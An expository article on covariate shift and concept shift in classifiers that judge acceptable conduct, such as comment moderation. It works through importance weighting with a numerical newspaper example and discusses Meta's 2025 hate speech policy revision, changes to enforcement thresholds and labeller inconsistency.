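# Covariate shift and concept shift in classifiers of acceptable conduct, when the norm itself may change

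## Classifiers of acceptable conduct and the two parts of their data

A classifier of acceptable conduct is a program that labels something a person has written, done or asked for as acceptable or unacceptable. Newspapers use such programs to screen reader comments, social media companies use them to find hateful posts, and chatbot developers use them to block requests for harmful help. Researchers have also built classifiers for everyday morality. Delphi, a publicly available research system, responds to a one-sentence description of an act with a verdict such as "rude", "ok" or "wrong". *Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models* (2024) describes both Delphi and NormBank, which sorts situations into ok, expected and unexpected.

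Engineers usually build these systems by supervised learning. They collect examples, get people to label each one, and adjust a model until its outputs match the labels. Then they apply the model to examples that nobody has labelled.

Two things can go wrong after that. People may begin to send kinds of comments that were rare in the training examples, while the standard for judging comments stays the same. Or the standard may change, making labels wrong that were right when they were written. Either can increase the number of mistakes, and a remedy for the first can be useless against the second. The standard is the *norm*, meaning whatever determines, at a given time and place, which cases count as acceptable, whether or not anyone has written it down.

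### Where the labels come from

*No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) uses 256,173 comments that readers sent to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. Professional community managers checked each comment before publication and rejected 16,850 of them, roughly 6.5%. The label records the manager's decision, 1 for rejected and 0 for accepted, with no separate judgment of whether the comment was abusive. A classifier trained on these labels therefore learns what one newsroom rejected during those twenty months.

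Some designs make this dependence explicit. In *Learning for Detecting Norm Violation in Online Communities* (2021), a community defines violations by supplying a dataset of actions that people have already labelled as such, and training turns the examples into a set of rules. Moral Stories, a crowdsourced dataset that *AI for identifying social norm violation* uses for testing, goes further and attaches a written norm to every item. One norm reads "You should not help companies generate pollution", and a biologist who takes a job with a maker of chemical fertilizers is labelled as violating it. The label is correct relative to that norm, although plenty of people would see nothing wrong with taking the job.

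*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that gives some idea of how much the norm affects labels. Three groups of 20 annotators labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered according to personal feeling, the second was told to apply detailed guidelines, and the third was told to apply a short definition of hate speech. Average agreement between annotators was 73.9% in the first group, 93.7% in the second and 72.5% in the third. On Fleiss' kappa, a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the figures were 0.20, 0.78 and 0.15. Since the posts were the same, the detailed guidelines made the difference, while the short definition did not raise agreement. This shows that detailed written guidelines can bring annotators with different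 opinions close to a single labelling. The sample is small, however, and high agreement shows only that the annotators applied one standard, which might be a bad one.

Such a rule reflects the time when it was written. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) advises people who write guidelines for a moderation system to refer to the region's hate speech laws and its current political climate, both of which change. The rule also doesn't settle every case. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) notes that experts may disagree even in criminal law, where definitions are about as strict as they can be, although nearly everyone agrees on some clear cases.

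Even the wording of the question can affect the labels. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, wrote simple codes for clothing, school meals, pets and forum comments, and collected judgements on 2,000 items under each code. Some participants said only whether certain features were present, such as obscene language, and the researchers counted the item as a violation if any forbidden feature was there. Other participants read the rule and said directly whether the item broke it. People found fewer violations when they judged the rule directly, although the two procedures should logically agree. The difference was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and pets and less than 8 for clothing and comments. Only 3.5% of individual forum comments received significantly different labels under the two procedures. Still, the labels for a norm depend on the procedure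 used to collect them, and a change of procedure can look like a change of norm.

### Inputs, labelling rule and error

Write X for the input, which is everything the classifier receives about a case: the text of a comment, perhaps with the thread it belongs to. Write Y for the correct label, acceptable or unacceptable. The *source* is the data on which engineers trained the classifier, and the *target* is the data it meets in use. Each is a probability distribution over pairs of inputs and labels, and each splits into two parts:

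P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X)

P(X) is how often each input occurs. P(Y|X) is the *labelling rule*, the probability of each label given the input. If the norm fully determines an input's label, the probability of "unacceptable" is 0 or 1, and the label is *deterministic*. If the label comes from one annotator picked at random from 20, and 15 of them would label the input "unacceptable", that probability is 0.75.

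One could also split the distribution into P(Y) and P(X|Y). Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, base the choice on whether X causes Y or Y causes X. In medical diagnosis, the class is the disease, which causes the symptoms. In credit card fraud, on their account, the behaviour determines the class. Moderation resembles the fraud case because the verdict on a comment depends on what it contains.

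The *error rate* of a classifier f is the probability that its output on a randomly drawn case differs from the correct label:

error(f) = Σ P(x) · P(Y ≠ f(x) | x), summed over all inputs x

In words, the error is the sum, over all inputs, of how often each input occurs multiplied by the chance that the classifier is wrong about it. This sum depends on both parts of the data, so the error can rise without any change to the classifier, because the input frequencies have changed or because the correct labels have.

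The *support* of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce. If every comment in the source is in German, a comment in Turkish lies outside the source's support, and the source labels contain no direct evidence about how well the classifier will do on it. A dialect that appears in one of every thousand source comments is inside the support, but the source has few examples of it.

### New contexts and changed norms

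*Covariate shift* occurs when the contexts change but the norm stays fixed. A covariate, in statistics, is an input variable. P(X) differs between source and target, while P(Y|X) stays the same. In comment moderation, according to Justen and colleagues, this happens when the language of abuse changes or when abusers target different people, places or organisations. They consider it the more likely of the two shifts in their field.

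*Concept shift* occurs when the norm changes. P(Y|X) changes with it, so the same input should now get a different label. Examples are new hate speech regulations and a manager's decision to raise the threshold for restricting comments. Concept shift can happen even if the incoming comments stay the same.

Authors disagree about whether concept shift also requires P(X) to stay fixed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues (2012) require this for problems like moderation, and put cases where both parts change into a separate category that they considered impossible to solve at the time. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, likewise leave such cases out of their experiments because the problem becomes essentially unlearnable when nothing stays constant between source and target. Excluding these cases is sensible in an experiment but awkward when studying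 norms, since a newspaper that bans a kind of comment will presumably soon receive fewer of them, which changes P(X) too. The wider definition, which counts any change in P(Y|X) as concept shift whether or not P(X) also changes, suits the subject better.

Label shift is a change in the class frequencies, P(Y), while the distribution of inputs within each class, P(X|Y), stays the same. For example, a disease may become more common while its symptoms stay the same. The textbook *Machine Learning Q and AI* explains that covariate shift and concept shift usually change the class frequencies too. A change in the share of unacceptable comments therefore seldom needs separate treatment in moderation.

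Terminology in this literature is inconsistent, so readers have to check the formula each time. Covariate shift is also called "virtual drift" and "population drift", and concept shift is also called "real concept drift", "functional relation change" and "class definition change". "Concept drift" can mean concept shift or, as Justen and colleagues use it, any change in the joint distribution. Webb, Lee and colleagues distinguish concept drift from concept shift, and use the second term only for a model learned from one distribution and applied to data from another. Moreno-Torres and colleagues cite a paper that defines covariate shift as a change in P(Y|X), the reverse of the usual meaning.

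### Why "unacceptable" is a different kind of label from "cat"

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* illustrates covariate shift with a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then tested on cartoons. The classifier will probably do badly, but a cartoon cat is still a cat, and the labels on the old photographs are still correct. Someone repairing the classifier can keep all of them and add some cartoons to the training data.

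An editor who tightens the rules for comments can make a sentence unacceptable that was acceptable the day before. Every stored label on sentences like it is then immediately out of date. Labels on photographs of cats and dogs don't become outdated this way, because no rule change affects which animal a photograph shows.

The contrast is one of degree. Doctors can lower the blood pressure at which they diagnose hypertension, so that some patients previously classed as healthy are now classed as ill. González and colleagues count this kind of moved threshold as concept shift. But the old blood pressure readings are still usable, so a clerk can relabel the records by comparing each reading with the new threshold. Comments have no such measurement, so to relabel an archive of them under a revised norm, somebody generally has to judge them again or apply the revised rule to them, which for most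 rules also takes judgement.

The other difference is how well a judgement can be checked. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, compare two dermatologists who disagree about a mole with two people who disagree about a moral question. The dermatologists can order a biopsy, but for the moral question there is often no independent test and no expert consensus. Even if there are moral facts, no instrument detects them in a way that both parties would accept.

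Machine learning researchers have defended crowdsourced labels with the Condorcet jury theorem. Under this theorem, if each voter is more likely than not to be right and the voters judge independently, the majority is right more often than a single voter, and its reliability approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. Three voters who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 64.8% of the time. Schuster and Kilov grant that this explains a good deal about image and speech recognition. Annotators may disagree about a blurred face, for instance, but there is a fact about whose face it is, and a system can learn it from clear photographs of the same person. They deny that the benefit carries over to controversial moral judgements. The theorem presupposes that there is a right answer and that voters tend to choose it, and in a moral controversy nobody can verify that they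 do.

The theorem is useful, however, where an institution has adopted a rule. "Correct" can then mean "correct under this rule", so annotators can be right or wrong, and a majority vote will remove some of their mistakes. Röttger and colleagues treat disagreement among annotators who share a guideline as a problem to fix, because either someone misapplied the guideline or the guideline is inadequate. But if all the annotators are still using last year's guideline, adding more of them only increases confidence in the label that guideline gives.

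A norm is much more open to revision on some subjects than on others. Röttger and colleagues cite a study by Jiang and colleagues in eight countries, which found that people differed strongly over how harmful sexually explicit language is, but that people in all eight considered support for mass murder or human trafficking very harmful. This finding shows variation between places and does not prove anything about change over time, but it suggests that a realistic change of norm will reverse the labels on some kinds of comment and leave the rest unchanged.

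### A running example

In this hypothetical example, a newspaper uses a classifier to mark comments as acceptable or unacceptable. The comments come in three types. Type A comments discuss the article. Type B comments crudely mock politicians. Type C comments concern a controversy that has its own slang and had barely begun when the newspaper collected its training data. All the numbers in the example are invented.

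| Type of comment | Share of source | Share of target | Classifier's error under the old norm | Correct labels under the new norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 5% | same as before |
| B | 30% | 30% | 10% | reversed on every comment |
| C | 10% | 50% | 30% | same as before |

Under a given norm, each comment has exactly one correct label. Types A and C contain both acceptable and unacceptable comments. The old norm allows every comment of type B, but the classifier wrongly flags a tenth of them. Within each type, the same comments appear in the same proportions in source and target, so only the mix of types changes.

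The error on the source follows from the first and third columns of figures:

0.60 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03 + 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.09

The classifier is wrong on 9% of source comments. Each type contributes three of those nine percentage points, even though type C is one-sixth as common as type A.

In the first scenario, the new controversy grows and the mix shifts from the source column to the target column, but the norm does not change. All three types occur in the source, so no target comment falls outside the source's support. Type C is five times as common in the target as in the source, a ratio that statisticians call an importance weight.

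In the second scenario the newspaper decides to stop accepting mockery of politicians, and every comment of type B changes from acceptable to unacceptable. Type B makes up 30% of both mixes, so the decision affects the same share of comments with or without the new controversy. Nobody retrains the classifier in either scenario.

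## New contexts under a fixed norm

Under covariate shift, the labelling rule is the same in the source (S) and the target (T), that is, P_S(Y | x) = P_T(Y | x). For a category like "unacceptable comment", this means that an editor who correctly applied today's norm to the newspaper's archive would leave the labels as they are. The newspaper may still receive kinds of comment it hasn't seen before.

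*Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020), a survey by Facebook researchers, describes how people began to write hate speech about "the caravan" during the 2019 debate about migrants at the southern border of the United States. They used new words, such as "caravandals", that the enforcement systems did not recognize. A year later, COVID-19 set off a wave of hate speech against Asians. As the survey summarizes them, Facebook's rules already prohibited attacks on people for their ethnicity or national origin. A post that uses a new insult to attack migrants for where they come from breaks the existing rule, and the labels on older posts stay correct, but the classifier has no examples of the new insult.

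Halevy and colleagues consider new topics a more common problem than entirely new types of violation. One of their less clear cases is Facebook's response to bogus COVID-19 treatments. The company updated its guidance to reviewers to make clear that an existing policy on imminent physical harm applied. This is covariate shift only if the policy already covered such treatments before the update.

New contexts can also produce false alarms, as well as missed violations. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) describes a spam filter that is trained on a person's work mailbox and then used on the same person's private one. The filter will classify many private emails as spam because they differ from office mail in content, attachments and addresses. The task is the same in both mailboxes, which fits the survey's definition of domain adaptation, the branch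 of machine learning that deals with this situation.

### Deriving the importance weights

Suppose the newspaper wants to know how often its classifier is wrong about target comments, but has labels only for source comments. It can use a method from survey statistics called importance sampling, for which Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, cite work going back to 1952. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, applied it to covariate shift. The derivation takes three lines:

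(1) error_T(f) = Σ p_T(x) · P_T(Y ≠ f(x) | x)

(2) = Σ p_S(x) · [p_T(x) / p_S(x)] · P_T(Y ≠ f(x) | x)

(3) = Σ p_S(x) · w(x) · P_S(Y ≠ f(x) | x)

Line 1 defines the error rate on the target. Line 2 multiplies and divides each term by p_S(x), which requires p_S(x) to be above zero for every input that occurs in the target. Line 3 writes the ratio p_T(x)/p_S(x) as w(x), the importance weight, and replaces P_T with P_S. That replacement is the covariate-shift assumption. It is the only step that depends on the norm, and it fails if the norm has changed.

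Everything in line 3 except the weights concerns the source. The newspaper can therefore estimate the target error from n labelled source comments by adding up the weights of the comments that the classifier gets wrong and dividing by n.

In the running example, the source and target shares give weights of 0.20/0.60 = 1/3 for type A, 0.30/0.30 = 1 for type B and 0.50/0.10 = 5 for type C. The weighted source error is

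0.60 × 1/3 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 1 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 5 × 0.30 = 0.01 + 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.19

The true target error under the old norm is the same:

0.20 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.19

The classifier's error has risen from 9% to 19%, and the newspaper can find this out without labelling a single new comment.

### Estimating the weights without new labels

In practice the newspaper doesn't know these shares, so it has to estimate the weights. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains how to do this with a second classifier, a discriminator, that predicts whether a comment comes from the source or the target.

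The newspaper mixes equal numbers of source and target comments, ignores any verdicts on them, tags each with its period, and trains a logistic regression to predict the tag. For a comment x, the ideal output is the probability that x comes from the target period, p_T(x) / (p_T(x) + p_S(x)). The corresponding odds are p_T(x)/p_S(x), which is the weight. Logistic regression converts a score h(x) to a probability by the formula 1/(1 + exp(−h(x))), so the estimated weight is exp(h(x)).

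A pool of 100 source and 100 target comments from the example contains 10 source comments and 50 target comments of type C. A perfect discriminator therefore gives a type C comment a probability of 50/60, or 83%, of coming from the target, which is odds of 5 to 1. For type A the counts are 60 and 20, so the probability is 25% and the odds are 1 to 3. If the pool contains more comments from one period, the newspaper has to multiply the odds by the number of source comments and divide by the number of target comments.

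Real comments are harder to weight because they aren't sorted into three types and almost every one is unique. The discriminator has to generalise from features, and some features, such as the name of a minister who took office last month, indicate the period but have no bearing on acceptability. A powerful discriminator may learn to separate the two periods almost perfectly. Its odds then become extreme, and most source comments get a weight close to zero.

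Another way to estimate the ratio is kernel mean matching, which chooses weights that make the averages of many features agree between the weighted source and the target. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) replaces the separate estimator with a pretrained model that scores how well images and captions match. If a written prompt roughly describes the target images, the ratio can be obtained from the model's scores. This is convenient, but a newspaper usually can't describe its target in advance because it doesn't know what its readers will argue about.

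### What weighting costs

Weighting makes some labels count for more and others for less, so the same number of labels gives a noisier answer. A common measure of the loss is the *effective sample size*:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w², summed over the n labelled comments

If all the weights are equal, n_eff is n. If one comment carries all the weight, n_eff is 1. Correct weights average 1 over the source, so n_eff is roughly n divided by the mean squared weight, which in the running example is

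0.60 × 1/9 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.10 × 25 = 2.87

A thousand source labels are thus worth about 349.

Even this is optimistic here, because the formula assumes that the classifier's mistakes are equally unpredictable for all types, whereas type C has both the largest weight and the least predictable mistakes. Only about 100 of the 1,000 source comments are of type C, but they account for 15 of the 19 percentage points. Calculated directly, the standard error of the weighted estimate is about 2.7 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for an estimate from 1,000 labelled target comments. About 206 labelled target comments would give as precise an estimate as the 1,000 source comments.

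Some of this loss of precision brings no benefit. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* that a shift in a feature unrelated to the label still changes the weights and can add noise, even if the weights are exactly right. Suppose the newspaper launches an app and the share of comments sent from it rises from 10% to 50%, but the device has no bearing on the verdict or on the type of comment. The mean squared weight for the device alone is 2.78. Because device and type are independent, multiplying this by the figure for type gives 7.96, so the thousand labels are now equivalent to about 126 unweighted ones.

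Their remedy is to ignore such features. A network first learns from the source labels a short list of features that predict the label. The discriminator then estimates weights from those features alone, and a classifier trains on the weighted examples. With p raw features, d learned ones and a smoothness parameter β, the bound on the excess error improves from the order of n^(−β/(2β+p)) to n^(−β/(2β+d)), ignoring logarithmic factors. For β = 1, p = 10 and d = 2, halving the bound takes 16 times as much data with the learned features, compared with 4,096 times as much with the raw ones.

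These rates depend on the assumption that the learned features keep all the information in the input that is relevant to the label. Jiao and colleagues warn that if the features lose some of this information, the probability of a label given the features can differ between source and target even though the norm has not changed. The step from line 2 to line 3 then fails for the features, and weighting no longer gives the right answer.

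### Rare and absent inputs

If an input occurs in the target but never in the source, its weight is a positive number divided by zero. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a start-up that had this problem with a blood test for a disease of older men. The company had samples from patients but found it hard to get blood from healthy men, so it used university students for comparison. The students differed from the patients in age, hormone levels, diet and many other ways, so the two groups were easy to tell apart. The data included no healthy older men, whom the test would have to clear, and reweighting the students' samples could not make up for that.

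The word "caravandals" poses the same problem in moderation. If no source post contains it, there is no post to weight heavily. For cases like this, Halevy and colleagues suggest programmatic labelling, in which people who know the subject write quick rules that roughly label many posts. The labelled posts can serve as noisy training data or as a better-balanced batch for human reviewers. Because the norm is fixed, the reviewers can judge the new posts by the rule they already know, and the new labels can be added to the old ones.

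Inputs that are merely rare in the source have finite weights, but very large ones. One can cap them, or use the *relative density ratio*, which *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) adopts for its stability. For inputs alone, the formula is

w_α(x) = p_T(x) / (α · p_T(x) + (1 − α) · p_S(x))

When α = 0 this is the ordinary weight, and when α is above 0 it can never exceed 1/α, but the estimate becomes biased. In the running example, setting α = 0.1 lowers the weight of type C from 5 to about 3.6. After rescaling so that the weights average 1, the estimated error is 17% instead of the true 19%, but the effective sample size rises from 349 to about 460.

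Raising every weight to a power between 0 and 1 is a similar compromise. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) objects that analysts usually choose a single power and ignore their uncertainty about how much correction was appropriate. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much of the existing theoretical work assumes either that the weights have an upper limit or that they are known exactly. A newspaper can't safely assume either in the first week of a new controversy.

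### When weighting changes the trained classifier

One can use the weights to train the classifier as well as to measure its error. In training, the penalty for each mistake is multiplied by the comment's weight. Whether this improves the classifier depends on how flexible the model is.

Shimodaira proved that, for large samples, the best weight for each example is the density ratio, unless some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the true relation between inputs and labels, in which case equal weights are best. For moderate samples, the best weighting is between these two.

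To see why, suppose in the running example that a certain word appears in 5% of type A comments, where it is always harmless, and in 20% of type C comments, where it is an insulting slang term and always unacceptable. A very simple classifier has to treat the word the same way everywhere. In the source, flagging it causes mistakes on 0.60 × 5% = 3% of comments and allowing it causes mistakes on 0.10 × 20% = 2%, so ordinary training produces a classifier that allows it. With the weights, the figures become 1% for flagging and 10% for allowing, so training produces a classifier that flags it.

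If the existing classifier allows the word, the switch raises its error on type A from 5% to 10% and lowers its error on type C from 30% to 10%. Weighting therefore raises source error from 9% to 10% and lowers target error from 19% to 10%.

A more flexible classifier that takes the surrounding text into account can allow the word in type A and flag it in type C. Because it can classify both groups correctly, the weights don't determine which group it gets right. If it still does badly on new comments of type C, it was probably trained on too few of them, and counting each old one five times doesn't add any information about the slang.

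### Evidence from neural networks

Large neural networks are flexible in this sense, since they can often fit every training example. To test how weighting training examples affects such networks, Byrd and Lipton trained image classifiers on 5,000 pictures of cats and 5,000 of dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a strong effect early on, but it had largely disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. On a typical test image, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. The first figure is somewhat inflated because each weighting's label was a majority vote over nine runs. The effect also faded in BERT, a pretrained language model, when they trained it to recognise paraphrases. A penalty on large parameters restored some of the effect.

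Wang and Chatterji (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, trace the weakening of importance weights to the loss function rather than the size of the network. Under the standard cross-entropy loss, the penalty on an example shrinks exponentially as the network becomes more confident of the right answer. Multiplying that penalty by 256 is like lowering the network's score for the example by about 5.5, the natural logarithm of 256, which hardly matters once scores are large. If the loss shrinks polynomially instead, the weight keeps its influence, as they show in theory for linear models and in experiments with neural networks.

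Stopping early is another option. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of two others. With weights, the network had made balanced progress on all four digits by step 70, whereas without weights it began to tell the two rare digits apart only around step 183. In their simplified model, both kinds of training eventually reach the same solution.

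All three papers are imperfect evidence about covariate shift. Byrd and Lipton weighted whole classes, as did Zhao and Thrampoulidis, and the theory in Wang and Chatterji is about label shift. The effect of weighting should still fade under covariate shift, because a larger weight on an example changes little once the network classifies it correctly, wherever the weight comes from. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) tested covariate shift and found little difference in test accuracy, but it acknowledges that the datasets may have been unsuitable.

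More recent papers report better results. Jiao and colleagues compared four variants of their procedure on six synthetic and real datasets, and the one that combined learned features with weights had the highest mean accuracy. *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that classic weighting often degrades with deep models and high-dimensional data. Its method recomputes the weights throughout training, using the network's own features or its losses, and the paper reports good results on large modern datasets. But the method needs a small labelled sample from the target, so these results are little evidence of what a newspaper could achieve with only unlabelled comments.

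The three-line derivation holds for any fixed classifier, however large, so the newspaper can still use weights to estimate a neural network's error on the new mix of comments. It must use source comments held out of training, because a network that fits its training data perfectly has no errors there to weight. The newspaper can also use the estimate to choose between two trained classifiers. In the example of the ambiguous word, the classifier that allows the word has a lower unweighted error on source comments than the one that flags it (9% against 10%), but a higher weighted error (19% against 10%).

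## A changed norm, and changes in labels that only resemble one

In the second scenario of the running example, the newspaper stops accepting mockery of politicians. Under the old norm the classifier was wrong about the 10% of type B comments that it flagged. Under the new norm it is right about those and wrong about the other 90%, so its error on the source mix becomes

0.60 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03 + 0.27 + 0.03 = 0.33

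The error has risen from 9% to 33%, although readers are sending the same comments as before.

A different label for the same conduct counts as concept shift only if the circumstances are also the same, because circumstances can change a verdict even under a fixed norm. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* rule for Facebook and Instagram prohibits slurs but allows people to repeat one to condemn it. If more people start doing that, a larger share of the posts containing the slur will be acceptable, even though the rule hasn't changed.

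### A rule revised on a known date

A change of norm is easiest to recognise when it has a date. *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) reports that Meta rewrote its "hate speech" rule on 7 January 2025 and renamed the subject "hateful conduct". Meta publishes the earlier wording alongside the current one, so anyone can work out which labels the revision changed.

| Statement | Earlier wording | Revised wording | Effect on the label |
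|---|---|---|---|
| Gay people are mentally ill | Prohibited, as for every protected group | Expressly allowed | Becomes acceptable |
| Women should not serve in the military | Covered by the ban on economic exclusion | Expressly allowed | Becomes acceptable |
| Women are household objects | Prohibited by name | Entry deleted | Probably becomes acceptable |
| Members of a religion should be jailed for belonging to it | Not mentioned | Prohibited as political exclusion | May become unacceptable |
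| Members of a religion are thieves | Prohibited in Tier 1, the more severe tier | Prohibited in Tier 2 | Stays unacceptable |
| Immigrants are thieves | Prohibited in Tier 1 | Tier 2 does not cover immigration status | Apparently becomes acceptable |
| Jewish people are rats | Prohibited | Prohibited | Stays unacceptable |

The revision mostly permits more, though not everywhere, and it leaves many labels unchanged. It also changes some labels indirectly. For example, it moves accusations of theft from one tier to the other. Because Meta protects immigrants only against Tier 1 attacks, this seems to reverse the label on posts that accuse immigrants of theft, but not on posts that accuse groups protected against both tiers.

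Deleted entries are harder to interpret than new permissions. Axios (2025), in *Meta's new policies open gate to hate*, reported that users could now call ethnic groups "filth". Meta deleted the Tier 1 entry on comparisons to filth, but the revised Tier 2 prohibits insults that allege "dirtiness", and a moderator could reasonably apply that to the same post. Meta also dropped statements such as "I don't like" a group from the list of examples, but still promises in the introduction to remove expressions of contempt. Someone who relabels old posts under the new text will therefore have to decide some cases that it leaves unclear.

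Labels don't necessarily change on the date a norm is revised. According to Platformer's *Inside Meta’s dehumanizing new speech policies for trans people*, Meta announced changes to its speech policies early in the week, and its trust and safety staff and contractors began to learn on Thursday what the changes meant in practice. The new guidance gave moderators an example of a permitted sentence that called a trans person "it", a comparison the earlier rule had listed as a violation. A moderator who judged such a post between the announcement and the guidance might well have applied the old norm, even though the label would be dated after the revision.

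Meta justified the revision by saying that people can discuss these topics "on TV or the floor of Congress", as quoted by the digital rights group EFF. By this argument, Meta was bringing its rule into line with what people already accepted elsewhere. EFF replies that Meta applied the supposed standard selectively, particularly to allow more speech against LGBTQ+ people. In either case, the labels Meta's moderators should give changed in January 2025, because Meta decides what its own rule permits.

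A new rule can also change labels, as in political advertising. Halevy and colleagues explain that Facebook scrutinises advertisements about social issues, elections or politics more closely than ordinary commercial ones. Advertisers have to confirm their identity and location and add a "Paid for by" disclaimer, and the advertisements stay in a public library for seven years. Introducing a requirement like this causes concept shift, because an advertisement without a disclaimer becomes unacceptable even though its text is the same.

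But the category also includes advertisements that relate to existing or proposed legislation. Suppose a manufacturer advertises heat pumps, and a month later the government proposes a law to subsidise them. The advertisement may now need a disclaimer. If it does, a classifier that reads only the text has to give the same input a different label, just as it would after a revision of the rule. But the rule hasn't changed. It already covered proposed legislation, and the label changed because a law was proposed.

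### A standard that moves gradually

Many standards have no published text or revision date. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of "aggression", which a 1960 dictionary defined as an unprovoked attack or invasion. Some people now apply the word to making too little eye contact or asking somebody where they are from. The concepts of abuse, bullying, trauma and prejudice have widened in similar ways. Psychologists call this concept creep, and the paper takes no position on whether it is good or bad.

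Written rules can also change gradually. Before 2025, Meta had already made smaller revisions to its hate speech rule, such as merging a third tier into the second and adding an exception for people who curse the opposite sex after a romantic break-up. A series of exceptions like that one can move a standard a long way without any of them attracting much attention.

A gradual change causes problems for a classifier because its training data mix several versions of the standard. Suppose the newspaper has no written rule on jokes about religion and asks one randomly chosen reader to label each joke. At the start, 20% of readers find such jokes unacceptable, rising steadily to 60% over two years. Across the archive, 40% of the labels are "unacceptable", so a classifier that chooses the more common label will accept the jokes, even though 60% of readers now find them unacceptable. The majority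 view changed after 18 months, but no one made a decision that month, so someone looking for the date of the change wouldn't find one.

### A changed threshold for acting

An institution can also keep a rule but change how certain it must be of a violation before enforcing the rule. Halevy and colleagues write that a social network may remove a post immediately if a classifier is very confident that the post breaks the rules. It sends less certain cases to human reviewers and removes the post if several of them agree that it breaks the rules. During the review, the network may show the post to fewer people.

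Suppose three quarters of a large pool of reviewers would say that a certain post breaks the rule. If the network requires two randomly chosen reviewers to agree, it removes the post with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 56%. If it starts requiring three, the probability falls to 42%, even though neither the rule nor any reviewer's opinion of the post has changed.

This is concept shift if the label records whether a post was removed, as the community managers' decisions did in Justen and colleagues' paper. In that case P(Y|X) has changed, and the classifier should change with it. If the label records whether the post breaks the rule, the correct labels are the same as before, and an engineer who trains on removals will teach the classifier a laxer rule than the one in force.

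Meta changed its enforcement on the same day as its rule, so their effects are hard to separate in later data. Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) estimates that Meta could stop enforcement in 97% of key areas, including hate speech and incitement to violence. The figure is a campaign group's projection. If enforcement did fall, more posts comparing people to rats would stay online, even though the comparison still breaks the rule.

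### Recorded labels and correct labels

So far Y has stood for the label that a case deserves. Engineers only have R, the label that somebody recorded, and the relation between the two is

P(R = unacceptable | x) = P(Y = unacceptable | x) · [1 − m(x)] + P(Y = acceptable | x) · a(x)

Here m(x) is the chance that the labellers miss a violation and a(x) is the chance that they see one where there is none. A new norm changes P(Y | x). Tired labellers, different labellers or a reworded question can change m(x) or a(x) instead, and in the data this may look exactly like a new norm.

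In the running example, every type B comment is acceptable under the old norm. If labellers mistakenly reject 5% of them, P(R = unacceptable | x) averages 5% over these comments. If that average rises to 15%, the newspaper may have banned about a tenth of them, or the labellers may be making three times as many mistakes. The newspaper should retrain its classifier in the first case and its labellers in the second, but it can't tell from the percentage alone which has happened.

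### Labellers who give different answers

People sometimes judge the same case differently on different days. In *Moral Change or Noise*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with a moral question. They showed people pairs of hypothetical patients and asked which patient should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the number of children who depended on them, the years of life they would gain, their time on the waiting list, their past drinking and any violent crimes.

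The researchers invited participants to five sessions, with up to three days between sessions. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed all the attention checks, and 404 of these completed at least three sessions. The results cover those 404, including 132 who completed all five. Each session contained 60 choices. Six scenarios appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and the positions of the patients shuffled so people wouldn't recognise them.

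The six scenarios differed in difficulty. In the two easiest, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the hardest pair, the features divided four against four. For each scenario, the researchers counted how often each participant chose the patient they usually chose. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the scenario, and more often on the difficult ones. They were also less consistent if they took more features into account or took longer to answer. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain all of the inconsistency, since careless people would presumably answer quickly.

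A labeller can contradict her own earlier verdicts without any change in P(R | x). If she rejects a comment with probability 0.9 every time she sees it, two of her verdicts on it will differ 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. If a newspaper asked her to relabel its archive, she would reverse about 18% of her verdicts on such comments. Both sets of labels would come from the same distribution, but the newspaper might mistake the reversals for a new norm.

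Keswani and colleagues therefore also looked for changes in how people decided. From each participant's 60 choices in a session they fitted a logistic model, which gives each feature a weight. They then had the models from two sessions predict the same 10,000 random comparisons, and calculated

model stability = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

where p_obs is the share of comparisons on which the two models agree and p_exp is the share on which they would agree by chance. If the models agree on 80% of comparisons and chance would produce 50%, the stability is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. A value of 1 means complete agreement.

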